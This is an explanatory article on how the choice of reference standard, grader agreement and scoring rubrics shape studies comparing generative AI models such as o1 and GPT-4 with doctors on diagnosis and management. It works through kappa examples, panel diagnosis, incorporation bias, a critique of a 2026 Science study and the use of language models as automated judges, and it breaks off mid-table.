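# Choice of Reference Standard in Studies Comparing Generative AI with Clinicians

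## What a reference standard is and how an imperfect one distorts a comparison

Generative AI systems, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, can read a description of a patient and propose a diagnosis. Researchers have tested how well they do this, sometimes giving doctors the same task for comparison. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) covers 83 such studies from the six years to June 2024, 17 of which included doctors. To score the answers, researchers must first decide what counts as correct. The reference standard is the answer they score everyone against, or the procedure for producing that answer. Many papers call it the "ground truth" or "gold standard".

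News reports tend to leave out the reference standard. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gave 67% for an OpenAI model and 55% for physicians without explaining what counted as correct. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study behind the article, explains that two doctors read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and wrote down a final diagnosis. The same two doctors then graded the answers, so "correct" meant close to what they had concluded. That may well be a good standard, but it rests on the doctors' judgement, which can be wrong.

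### Five choices

Researchers comparing generative AI with clinicians have to make five choices. The first is the source of the cases, which may be vignettes (written cases prepared for a test), published teaching cases or the records of real patients. The second is the reference standard. The third is the comparator, meaning the doctors whose performance is compared with the AI's. These may be trainees or specialists, and they may be paid to answer questions on a screen or may have treated the patients months earlier without knowing that anyone would score them. The fourth is who or what grades the answers, since a free-text answer rarely matches the reference word for word. The grader may be an outside doctor, one of the researchers or another language model. The fifth is the outcome. A system can do well at including the right diagnosis in a list of ten and much worse at ranking it first,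 and neither figure measures whether patients recovered.

People easily confuse these choices because the same diagnosis can serve as a comparator or as the reference standard. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, a study of hospital records in Johannesburg by Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), the researchers scored the diagnoses that ward doctors recorded during ordinary care, along with the AI's, against a specialist panel. The ward's diagnosis was therefore a comparator in the main analysis, but the researchers used it as the reference standard when they picked out the cases on which the ward and the models disagreed most.

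### Kinds of reference standard, from hard to soft

The reference standards in use differ mostly in how much they depend on judgement. Those that depend on it least are tests that detect the disease itself, such as a biopsy that a pathologist reads under the microscope. A biopsy can establish whether the sampled tissue was diseased, but it provides little information about patients whom nobody had reason to biopsy. It can also miss a tumour if the needle passes beside it, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* lists this sampling error among the causes of false negatives. Reading the slide takes judgement too. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes bone marrow morphology, the sorting of marrow cells by their appearance, as one of the areas of diagnostic pathology where observers differ most.

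Studies often use scans and X-rays instead of tissue as the reference standard, but these vary widely in how much disease they detect. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In research that checked images against tissue from human cadavers, a cone-beam CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray) detected 89% of the disease, while a single ordinary dental X-ray detected 27%. Researchers who use readings of that X-ray as the reference standard will label roughly three-quarters of the disease as healthy.

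A published or discharge diagnosis is a somewhat weaker reference standard. The final diagnosis of a published teaching case usually has good evidence behind it, but editors choose such cases because they are instructive, so they differ greatly from the cases seen on an ordinary day in a clinic. Discharge diagnoses come from ordinary patients, but they record what the treating team believed when it sent the patient home, so they cannot show that the team was wrong. This makes them nearly useless for testing whether an AI beats the treating doctors, since every disagreement counts as an AI error by definition.

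A grader can use guidelines to check whether an answer follows agreed practice on questions such as how soon a patient should be seen, but the grader still has to apply them to the case. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists used the same guidelines and transcripts to judge which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair, and the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were treated as correct.

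When no single test can establish the diagnosis, as in heart failure or dementia, researchers often ask several experts to review everything known about the patient and decide. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) call this a panel diagnosis in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*. The method has the merit of resembling good clinical practice, but when the AI and the panel disagree, the study cannot show which is wrong.

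A rubric is an even softer standard. It is a list of items worth points, which graders use for open-ended answers such as a treatment plan. The score reflects how many of the points its writers thought of appear in the answer, so a good idea they didn't think of earns nothing. Preference ratings use no right answer at all. Raters see two responses and pick one, which shows which response they like, and people can like a fluent wrong answer.

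Patient outcomes do not fit neatly on this scale. Death within a year can be established without a panel, but patients can recover after a wrong diagnosis or die after a correct one, so an outcome does not show whether the diagnosis was correct. Alkhattab and Bokhary found this problem in two dental studies whose researchers had labelled X-rays by how treatment turned out three and nine years later. The labels did not depend on anyone's reading of the image, which is an advantage, but they tested prediction of treatment success, not detection of the disease.

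### Agreement between raters, and kappa

With so many standards resting on judgement, researchers usually report how well the judges agree. Plain percentage agreement flatters them, because two people who answer at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives it, the formula is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and Pₑ is the share on which chance alone would make them agree. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

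Suppose two doctors each read 100 X-rays for pneumonia. Both say yes to 40, both say no to 40, and they split on the other 20, ten each way, so they agree on 80%. Each doctor says yes half the time, so they would agree on 50% by chance (0.5 × 0.5 for yes plus the same for no). Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If pneumonia is rare, and both say yes to 5, both say no to 75, and they again split evenly on 20, they still agree on 80%. But each doctor now says no 85% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 74.5% and kappa falls to about 0.22.

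Kappa also drops this way in real studies, so a reader needs both kappa and the percent agreement. Brodeur and colleagues report that two doctors graded the diagnoses OpenAI's model proposed for published teaching cases and agreed on 84% of them, with a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for near misses) of 0.66. On the tests the model proposed, they agreed on 86%, but kappa was 0.28 because nearly all the test plans got the top mark, which made chance agreement high.

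Kappa measures whether raters agree with each other (reliability), not whether they are correct (validity). In one study that Alkhattab and Bokhary cite, two specialists read 1,717 dental X-rays and disagreed on 22% of teeth, for a kappa of 0.56. Even if they had agreed on every tooth, both would have missed most of the disease because it was not visible on the X-rays.

### A worked example

If an expert panel makes a yes/no diagnosis correctly in 90% of cases, a perfect system scored against that panel gets 90%, because it is marked wrong whenever the panel is wrong.

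Now compare an AI that is right 95% of the time with a doctor who is right 90% of the time. The AI's errors have nothing to do with the panel's. The doctor trained in the same way as the panellists and makes half of the mistakes they make. Over 1,000 cases, the scoring goes like this:

| | AI | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the panel is right | 855 | 850 |
| Wrong, and the panel is wrong in the same way | 5 | 50 |
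| Right, but the panel is wrong | 95 | 50 |
| Wrong, but the panel is right | 45 | 50 |
| Score against the panel | 86% | 90% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 90% |

The AI agrees with the panel in 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.9 where both are right, plus 0.05 × 0.1 where both are wrong). The doctor agrees with it in 90%, made up of 85% where both are right and 5% where both are wrong. The doctor scores higher despite being less accurate, so a paper that reported these results honestly would wrongly conclude that the AI falls short of doctors.

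The reversal happens because the panel is inaccurate and the doctor makes some of the same errors. If the doctor's errors were also independent of the panel's, the doctor would score 82%, and the AI would keep a lead slightly smaller than the true one. The doctor overtakes the AI after sharing more than 30% of the panel's errors. Shared errors can also favour the AI. An AI with the same 95% accuracy that made only mistakes the panel also made would score 95%, which is more than a perfect system could score.

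The example shows a bad case. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* includes simulations of two tests scored against the same imperfect standard. Under realistic conditions, the error in the estimated difference between the tests was often fairly small, but it became large when one test's errors were closely correlated with the standard's and the other's were not. This is a concern when doctors set the reference standard for comparing other doctors with generative AI, because the two groups of doctors may share errors that the AI does not.

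When a test is assessed on its own, errors independent of the reference standard's errors usually make it look worse than it is, and errors strongly shared with the reference usually make it look better, as *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives figures for the second case. A test that catches 80% of sick patients appears to catch 96% when the reference catches only half of them and the two tend to catch the same patients.

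### What the distortion looks like in data

Using a panel's majority answer as the reference standard limits everyone's score, including an expert's, when its members disagree. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, assume that if three of five doctors chose the majority answer, another doctor has a 60% chance of choosing it too. On 100 such cases, that doctor should score about 60% and has roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of reaching 80%. If nine in ten doctors agree on each case, the chance of reaching 80% is 99%.

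They checked the model on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, and tested three other radiologists and several recent AI models on the same images. The three radiologists averaged 95% accuracy where the five had been unanimous and 63% where the five had split three to two. The comparison with AI also changed. For spotting support devices such as tubes, readers were scored on F1, which runs to 100 and combines the share of true findings a reader catches with the share of the reader's findings that are true. The radiologists scored 98 on the unanimous images, more than 22 points above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On the split images, the radiologists scored 72 and the models about 76. An average over all the images would have shown something close to a tie, hiding the radiologists' large lead on the unanimous ones. Because the exercise treats the majority label as correct, it does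 not show how often the majority was wrong.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) scored the same judgments against two reference standards. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once alone and once with a deliberately mediocre image classifier. Against the labels from the public repository that supplied the images, the classifier's help raised accuracy significantly, from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two radiology trainees then regraded the images and judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant.

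This does not prove that the help was worthless. The second analysis had about half as many images, so it could detect less, and the two estimated effects were similar (odds ratios of 1.23 and 1.16). The new panel was also not obviously more accurate, since its members' kappa on the yes/no question was 0.38 before discussion. The effect on the baseline is clearer. Changing the standard and dropping the doubtful images moved the students' unaided score by 18 points, several times the effect of the AI. A student who called all 27 remaining knees diseased would have scored 77.8%. The classifier had also learned from the repository's labels, so it could repeat the repository's mistakes on some images, and a student who followed it there would have been marked correct against those labels.

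Alkhattab and Bokhary found that this arrangement is normal in dental AI. Of 44 studies, 34 scored the system against a human reading of the same image or against a standard that the paper did not make clear. One commercial product detected 92.3% of disease in a study where two readers of the same X-rays set the reference standard, and 47.9% in another where specialists set it using CT scans. The studies also differed in size and patients, so the gap illustrates the standard's effect but does not measure it.

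### Incorporation bias

Another fault, called incorporation bias, arises when the test being evaluated helps determine the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* gives the example of a researcher who asks whether a hand X-ray predicts which broken fingers will need surgery, and uses whether the surgeon operated as the reference standard. The surgeon looked at the X-ray before deciding, so it will seem to predict well partly because it influenced the decision.

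In comparisons of AI with doctors, the reference standard can include the answers of either side. The discharge diagnosis is the plainest example, because the treating doctors wrote it. Bassett and colleagues guarded against this by having specialist panels settle on a diagnosis before they saw the ward's or a model's. However, they sent 20 cases of sharp disagreement to senior panels that could see both the first panel's diagnosis and the models'. The senior panels may have judged well, but they weighed the models' arguments in reaching their diagnoses.

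The standard remedy is to withhold the test results from the panel, but a panel that knows less will make more mistakes. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for an ear disorder, hid the results of those tests from its six-member panel but showed it the results of tympanometry, a pressure test of the eardrum, because ear clinics already rely on it. Bertens and colleagues suggest staged unblinding, in which the panel decides once without the test result and again with it, so that readers can see how much the result changed the decision. Only two of the 81 panel studies they reviewed had done this.

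Blinding the panel to the AI's answers does not prevent shared errors. If the panel and the AI both read the same blurred X-ray or incomplete medical note, both can miss the same disease. Only information that the AI did not have, such as a later scan or a biopsy, can reveal the mistake.

### An old problem in diagnostic research

All of this predates AI, and the oldest study in the review by Bertens and colleagues dates from 1990. Of the 63 studies that reported panel size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three, which the reviewers thought low, given that researchers use panels because the diagnosis is difficult. Of the 81 papers, 67 (83%) left out information needed to repeat the procedure, and only 29 explained how the panel handled disagreements. Reporting did not improve over time. In *The LEADING guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 reporting standards for such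 panels, applied them to 30 published studies and found that, on average, a third of the items were missing.

Panels also tend to answer yes or no when the right answer is "probably". In a simulation for a symposium on evaluating medical tests, Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018) set out to show how this forced choice alone can bias the estimated accuracy of whatever is being compared with the panel's diagnosis. Bertens and colleagues recommend recording how certain the panel was, so that researchers can give doubtful cases less weight.

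*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three statistical corrections for an imperfect standard. All three require the standard's error rates for sick and healthy patients separately, and assume that its errors are independent of the test's. The error rate of a panel of two or three experts is seldom known. When one group of doctors scores another, independence is the assumption least likely to hold.

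## One model scored against six standards: the 2026 Science study of o1

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1 models six kinds of medical test and compared the results with those of doctors. OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and has since replaced it with much stronger models, so its scores are a poor guide to current AI. The study is more useful as evidence about measurement. The model stayed almost the same (o1-preview in five experiments, the finished o1 in the sixth), while the cases, the reference standard, the doctors and the graders changed. The model's lead over doctors ranged from undetectable to 48 percentage points.

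In the table, an attending is a fully qualified senior doctor in an American hospital, and a resident is a doctor in training.

| Cases | Reference standard | Doctors compared | Grader agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 published teaching cases (CPCs) | The published final diagnosis | Doctors from an earlier study, on 101 of the cases | 84%, kappa 0.66 | Correct diagnosis in the list in 78.3% of cases, first in 52% |
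| 20 NEJM Healer teaching cases, each in four stages | A 10-point scale for written reasoning, and a list of "cannot-miss" diagnoses | Attendings and residents from an earlier study | 99%, kappa 0.89 | Perfect score on 78 of 80 answers, against 28 of 80 for attendings; no significant lead on cannot-miss diagnoses |
| 5 Grey Matters cases on what to do next | Rubrics from expert panels | 92 doctors from an earlier trial, half of them with GPT-4 | Kappa 0.71 | Median 89%, against 34% for doctors without AI |
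| 6 Landmark diagnostic cases | A rubric from the researchers who ran an earlier trial | 50 doctors from that trial, half of them with GPT-4 | Kappa 0.42 | Median 97%, against 74% for doctors without AI (p = 0.055) |
| 5 primary care cases asking for probabilities | An expert panel's estimates from published research | 553 clinicians from an earlier survey | No grading needed | Similar to GPT-4, usually closer than the clinicians |
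| 76 emergency patients | Two doctors' review of the full record | 2 attendings, tested alongside the AI | 54%, kappa 0.51 | 67.1% at triage, against 55.3% and 50.0% |

The abstract mentions a baseline of hundreds of physicians, but most of that number comes from the 553 clinicians who answered only the probability questions. The emergency comparison, which drew most of the news coverage, had a baseline of two doctors.

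### Teaching cases and the Bond score

For each CPC, o1-preview wrote a list of possible diagnoses, and two of the study's authors graded it with the Bond score. A list earns 5 if it includes the exact diagnosis at any rank and 0 if nothing in it comes close. One patient in the 2024 preprint by Brodeur and colleagues had a skin infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix*. The model ranked anthrax first and the right infection third, and the list scored 5.

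The same 143 lists therefore give very different results depending on what counts as correct. o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases and somewhere in the list in 78.3%. If close and merely helpful suggestions count too, the figure is 97.9%.

Because the journal had already published these cases, o1-preview might have seen some of the answers in training. To check, Brodeur and colleagues compared its accuracy on cases from before the model's training cutoff (79.8%, or 87 of 109) and after it (73.5%, or 25 of 34), and found no significant difference (p = 0.59). With only 34 later cases, the comparison could easily have missed a true drop of 20 points. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI professor at the University of Surrey, says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that contamination is unlikely but that only a prospective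 study could exclude it.

o1-preview also proposed the next tests for 136 of the cases. The graders compared its plan with what the hospital had done and judged 87.5% of the plans correct, 11% helpful and 1.5% unhelpful. This part had no doctors for comparison.

### Written reasoning and dangerous diagnoses

The NEJM Healer cases are virtual patients that the journal's publisher uses for teaching. Two attendings marked o1-preview's write-ups on R-IDEA, a scale for how well a doctor documents clinical reasoning. o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, GPT-4 on 47 of 80, attendings on 28 of 80 and residents on 16 of 72. This scale favors a model that always writes out its reasoning in full, since a doctor can write a short note and still reach the right conclusion.

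The researchers then measured an outcome closer to what a patient would care about, the share of must-not-miss diagnoses that o1-preview named from the triage information alone. An earlier study had listed these diagnoses for each case. The model's median was 92%, which was not significantly higher than the median for GPT-4, the attendings or the residents. This comparison used 18 cases with one attending's answer for each, so it could have detected only a large difference. Still, on the same teaching cases, o1-preview won by a wide margin on the previous outcome and had no clear advantage on this one.

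### The two trials that supplied the rubrics and the doctors

Doctors' scores were already available for the Landmark and Grey Matters cases because some of the same researchers had used the cases in two randomised trials of GPT-4.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped doctors to diagnose. Its cases came from a 1994 study of diagnostic computer programs, which used 105 real patient cases. These have never been released publicly, so a model could not have memorised them. Four of the authors chose six, excluding simple and extremely rare cases. They also replaced giveaway terms, so "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash.

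Participants named up to three diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The final diagnosis was worth at most 2 points, and the other answers made up most of the score. Fifty doctors had an hour to do as many of the six cases as they could. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one.

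GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it (interval 2 to 30). This was a secondary result, but it attracted the most attention. Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, wrote a commentary titled "Large Language Models—Misdiagnosing Diagnostic Excellence?" In a passage that his centre reproduces in UCSF CoDEx's *New Commentary*, he recalls audience members asking, "Are we going to be out of a job?" The trial gives limited grounds for that worry because, as Goh and colleagues note, clinicians had curated and summarised the cases beforehand, so nobody had to interview a patient or decide which information to collect.

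Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, moved from diagnosis to management (decisions about tests and treatment). They adapted five cases from Grey Matters, a podcast series about decisions with no clear right answer. For each case, a panel of five (a member of the study team, two generalists and two specialists) wrote a rubric through repeated rounds of discussion. The rubrics gave points for every answer the panels thought reasonable and deducted none for wrong ones.

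Among the 92 doctors who took part, those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%. The researchers warn that the scale has no pass mark, so a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail. A higher score means a more comprehensive answer.

Goh and colleagues print one full rubric in their supplement. It covers a 72-year-old woman who develops short spells of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, after emergency gallbladder surgery. The central decision is whether to start a blood thinner at treatment dose. That question is worth 9 of the rubric's 23 points, with 2 for saying yes, the panel's preferred choice, and 7 for naming the factors that would influence the decision.

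In its printed answer to the same case, GPT-4 avoided committing itself on the blood thinner, so it did not get the 2 points. The rubric has no penalties, so GPT-4 lost no points when it later justified its choice of drug by the patient's "CKD stage II", a mild kidney disease that appears nowhere in the case description.

In an early version of the trial report, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that the doctors with GPT-4 might have scored higher only because they wrote longer answers. In the published version, the researchers reported that every extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points, and that adjusting for length cut the GPT-4 group's advantage from 6.5 points to 3.7. That adjustment may go too far, since an answer can be longer because the doctor thought of more good things to do.

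### o1-preview on the borrowed cases

Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the same cases, graded its answers with the same rubrics and compared its scores with the earlier ones. On Grey Matters, o1-preview's median was 89%, against 42% for GPT-4, 41% for doctors with GPT-4 and 34% for doctors with only conventional resources such as internet searches. The team estimated the average lead with a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some cases being harder and some test-takers stronger than others. The estimated lead over doctors without AI was 48.4 points (interval 38.3 to 58.5).

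On the Landmark cases, o1-preview scored 97% and doctors with conventional resources scored 74%. A statistical model estimated o1-preview's lead at 20.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9, so the difference just missed statistical significance.

### Probabilities from the medical literature

The probability experiment scored answers against reference ranges based on published research, not doctors' opinions. An expert panel had worked out the ranges for an earlier study, which had asked 553 clinicians how likely a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Brodeur and colleagues put the same questions to o1-preview 100 times each.

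The clinicians did badly. For a patient with a positive stress test for heart disease, their median estimate was 70%, while the reference range was 2% to 11%. GPT-4's median was 68.7% and o1-preview's was 10.9%, just inside the range. If the clinicians' median had been the reference standard, GPT-4 would have looked very accurate and o1-preview very inaccurate.

In the urinary infection case, the reference range from the literature after a positive test was 0% to 8.3%. o1-preview's median estimate was 90% and the clinicians' was 80%. Scored against the clinicians, o1-preview would have been roughly right, but against the literature it was further off than they were. This was the only one of the preprint's twelve estimates where the clinicians had the smaller average error.

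### The emergency patients

The emergency experiment is the strongest part of the study, because the doctors and the AI answered the same questions in the same period and the graders did not know whose answers they were reading. The researchers randomly selected patients from two weeks of emergency arrivals at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They included only patients who were later admitted, so the results do not cover those well enough to go home.

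o1, GPT-4o and two attendings in internal medicine each read what the record contained at three points: triage, the emergency doctor's assessment and admission to a ward or intensive care. Each then gave a list of possible diagnoses. The attendings were giving second opinions from a screen. They never met the patients, and the study did not score the emergency doctors who treated them.

Two physician co-authors, Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, set the reference standard from the full records. According to the preprint, they worked separately and then settled their differences in person. Because they read the later visits, they had information that neither the AI nor the two attendings had, and could catch mistakes that anyone would make from the early notes. Their verdict still depended on what the hospital had investigated and written down.

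Kanjee and Rodman also graded the answers, so the researchers disguised where each answer came from. Software extracted the diagnoses, a separate language model spelled out the abbreviations, and no list had more than five items. An emergency doctor compared 100 disguised lists with the originals and found one whose meaning had changed. The disguise worked, since the graders answered "can't tell" for 84% and 94% of the lists when asked whether a human or an AI had written them.

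The graders gave the same Bond score in 496 of 911 ratings, or 54%. That is low, but the main analysis measured only whether a list scored at least 4, so disagreements between 4 and 5 did not affect it. The graders discussed their differing ratings and agreed on a final score. Because the grading was blind, random inconsistency should make differences between the AI and the doctors harder to detect without favouring either.

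The table shows the number and percentage of the 76 patients for whom each list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. o1's lead at triage, which made the news, was nine patients over one doctor and thirteen over the other.

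### An eLetter's objections

*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, reprints an eLetter, an online comment that *Science* publishes on its papers. The eLetter makes three objections, mostly to the comparison of 89% with 34%.

The most important problem is that the scoring favours long answers. One Grey Matters question, about a patient losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items. Ordering a CT scan of the abdomen earns the same single point as asking whether the patient can afford food, and unnecessary tests lose no points. The scoring of test plans for the CPCs has the same problem. For a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and still earned the middle mark of "helpful".

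The researchers' own length analysis supports the objection for Grey Matters, but the objection is much weaker elsewhere. On the 101 CPCs that doctors had also attempted, o1-preview beat them on both top-10 and top-1 accuracy, and a longer list cannot improve top-1 accuracy. Human experts also give long lists. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* (Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues, 2024) found that expert discussants raised an average of 16.8 diagnoses per case in 75 Massachusetts General Hospital teaching cases, against 15.5 for GPT-4. A long test plan can also score zero, as in one preprint example where o1-preview listed 20 investigations for a patient with too much ammonia in the blood but left out the ammonia test.

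Length alone probably doesn't explain the whole Grey Matters gap either. At 0.3 points per 100 characters, a 48-point lead would need about 16,000 extra characters per case, or well over 2,000 words. That rate comes from doctors' answers and may not apply to a model's, but GPT-4 was scored on the same rubric and o1-preview beat it by 41 points. The gap probably reflects both better answers and more items mentioned, and separating the two would require a rubric that deducts points for bad suggestions.

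The eLetter gives o1-preview's top-1 accuracy as 66.3% on the 101 shared cases, but does not mention the discrepancy with the paper's figure of 52% on all 143. If the 101 are part of the 143, o1-preview put the right diagnosis first in only about 7 of the other 42. That is hard to believe, so the two analyses probably defined a correct first diagnosis differently.

The eLetter also objects that five of the six experiments use historical controls, so the doctors' scores come from earlier publications. allenlimd's introduction overstates the problem by claiming that the doctors answered different cases, since the cases were the same in Grey Matters, Landmark, NEJM Healer and the probability experiment. In Grey Matters, however, the graders were different. Three doctors graded the original answers after practising together on pilot data, while two others graded o1-preview's answers, with no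 doctors' answers mixed in to blind them to the source. The conditions also differed, because the doctors had an hour for five cases and scored about 0.6 points higher for each extra minute they spent on a case.

These differences could account for several points, but probably not 48. The original graders came within 10% of each other on 82% of answers, so strict and lenient graders usually gave similar scores on these rubrics. Brodeur and colleagues could have checked by having the new graders mark a sample of the old answers.

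The last objection is that o1's lead in the emergency experiment shrank as information accumulated. Its lead over Doctor 1 fell from 11.8 points at triage to 10.5 and then 2.6. Its lead over Doctor 2 rose from 17.1 points to 19.7 before falling to 11.8. At the last step, the two doctors differed from each other by 9 points, more than o1 differed from the better of them.

The eLetter takes the shrinking lead as evidence that AI's advantage fades once doctors have enough information. That may be true, but the text at admission also included the admitting team's assessment and plan, so everyone could simply have agreed with the treating doctors' working diagnosis. Agreeing takes no diagnostic skill, and it would often have been correct because Kanjee and Rodman had derived the final diagnosis from the same record. To find out which explanation is correct, researchers would have to remove the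 assessments and leave the test results in.

The eLetter also lists the Landmark cases among those where the AI's advantage was "small or absent", because p was 0.055. This misreads the result. o1-preview's estimated lead was 20 points, larger than the 16-point lead that GPT-4 had over the same doctors on the same cases, which was significant at p = 0.03. The larger lead likely missed significance in part because the researchers ran o1-preview only once and GPT-4 three times. Long lists cannot explain the lead on these cases, because participants could list only three diagnoses and three next steps.

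### Why five cases leave so much doubt

The Grey Matters comparison uses 197 answers from doctors without AI, which sounds like plenty, but they all concern the same five patients. Suppose that the AI's lead differs from case to case with a standard deviation of *s*, that doctors answering the same case differ from each other with a standard deviation of *d*, and that *m* doctors answer each of *n* cases. The standard error of the average lead is then roughly

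√( s²/n + d²/(n × m) )

In the trial, doctors' scores had a standard deviation of about 15.5 points. If the lead varies by 20 points from case to case, which is only a guess, then five cases with 40 doctors each give a standard error of 9.0 points and a margin of error of at least 18. Recruiting 4,000 doctors per case would lower the standard error only to 8.9, while spreading the original 200 answers over 50 cases, with four doctors on each, would lower it to 3.0. Adding doctors reduces only the error from variation among doctors, which is already small.

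The published intervals do not fully capture this problem. In the preprint, the researchers ran o1-preview once on each Grey Matters case and estimated a lead of 49.0 points (interval 31.7 to 66.3). For the published version, they ran it three times per case and estimated 48.4 (38.3 to 58.5). The interval became 1.7 times narrower, almost exactly the square root of three, as expected from three independent samples. But the extra runs used the same five cases, so they show how consistent o1-preview is on those cases, not how it would do on others.

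A 48-point lead would probably remain after a reasonable adjustment for this, but a 20-point lead might not. Researchers also picked both sets of cases for interest and variety rather than at random, so the results apply most safely to similar cases.

The emergency experiment has the opposite weakness. Its 76 patients are a reasonable sample, but two doctors cannot represent doctors in general, especially when one did clearly better than the other.

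### The authors' cautions and the experts' reactions

The preprint's title claimed "superhuman performance", but the published title drops the phrase. In the discussion, Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text, that clinicians had tidied many of the cases beforehand, which may favor AI, and that the work covers internal and emergency medicine at most. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept because emergency doctors mostly have to decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. They also acknowledge that o1-preview did not clearly improve on earlier models in the cannot-miss and Landmark comparisons. The abstract still states that the model outperformed physician baselines in all experiments, which is hard to reconcile with a non-significant result on cannot-miss diagnoses.

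Outside experts mostly praised the methods and disputed what the results mean for patients. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation exemplary and thought that AI had saturated this kind of benchmark. Carneiro objected to the press release, which claimed that the AI had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, since the task was to write second opinions. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon at the University of Edinburgh, said that a good list of possible diagnoses is not the same thing as better care. (He noted that he and the paper's senior authors are editors of the same journal.)

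Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made the most specific criticism, that the paper has no analysis of which patients o1 got wrong. Its errors could be concentrated among older people, those who speak little English or those with unusual symptoms, and the average would not reveal it. He also suggested that doctors in the management trial may have deferred to GPT-4, because they scored 41% with it and GPT-4 scored 42% alone. The trial cannot establish that, because doctors who added their own ideas to some of GPT-4's and rejected others could have reached the same average.

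## Regrading published studies with an automated judge

In the Grey Matters comparison, one set of doctors had marked the human answers and another set marked o1-preview's. Re-marking the old answers would have taken doctors many hours. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained an automated judge, a language model that does this kind of grading in place of a human. Their team overlaps heavily with the *Science* study's team and includes Kanjee and Rodman, who graded the emergency cases in that study.

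They began by collecting 9,217 scores that 11 doctors had given to answers in seven published studies, along with some unpublished scores of their own. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The collection, called GRAND-ROUNDS, covers the CPCs and the Healer, Landmark, Grey Matters and emergency cases.

### Three judges with the same rubric

Before training anything, Buckley and colleagues tested existing models as judges with the published rubric. On the Landmark cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the answers a mean score of 74%, the same as the doctors who had graded them. GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%. The answers and the rubric were identical, so the 17-point spread comes entirely from the judges, and it is about the size of GPT-4's lead over doctors in the original Landmark trial. A study that used Gemini to grade the AI's answers and Claude to grade the doctors'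 could find a lead that large even if the two sets were equally good.

Claude was the harshest of the three judges on the CPCs (71%, against 88% from doctors) but the most lenient on the emergency cases (82%, against 78%), so researchers could not correct for its bias as they could if it were always strict or always lenient. GPT-5, however, was also strict in another study. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five judges with doctors on 6,853 rubric items, and GPT-5 marked items as met nearly 19 points less often than the doctors did. Some other judges passed almost everything, so they agreed closely with the doctors on items the doctors had passed and did badly on the rest.

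The table shows how often each judge agreed with the doctors' score, meaning they differed by no more than one point on the Bond score (CPCs and emergency patients) or 10% of the total marks (the other cases). PrecepTron is the judge that Buckley and colleagues later trained.

| Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron | Doctors with each other |
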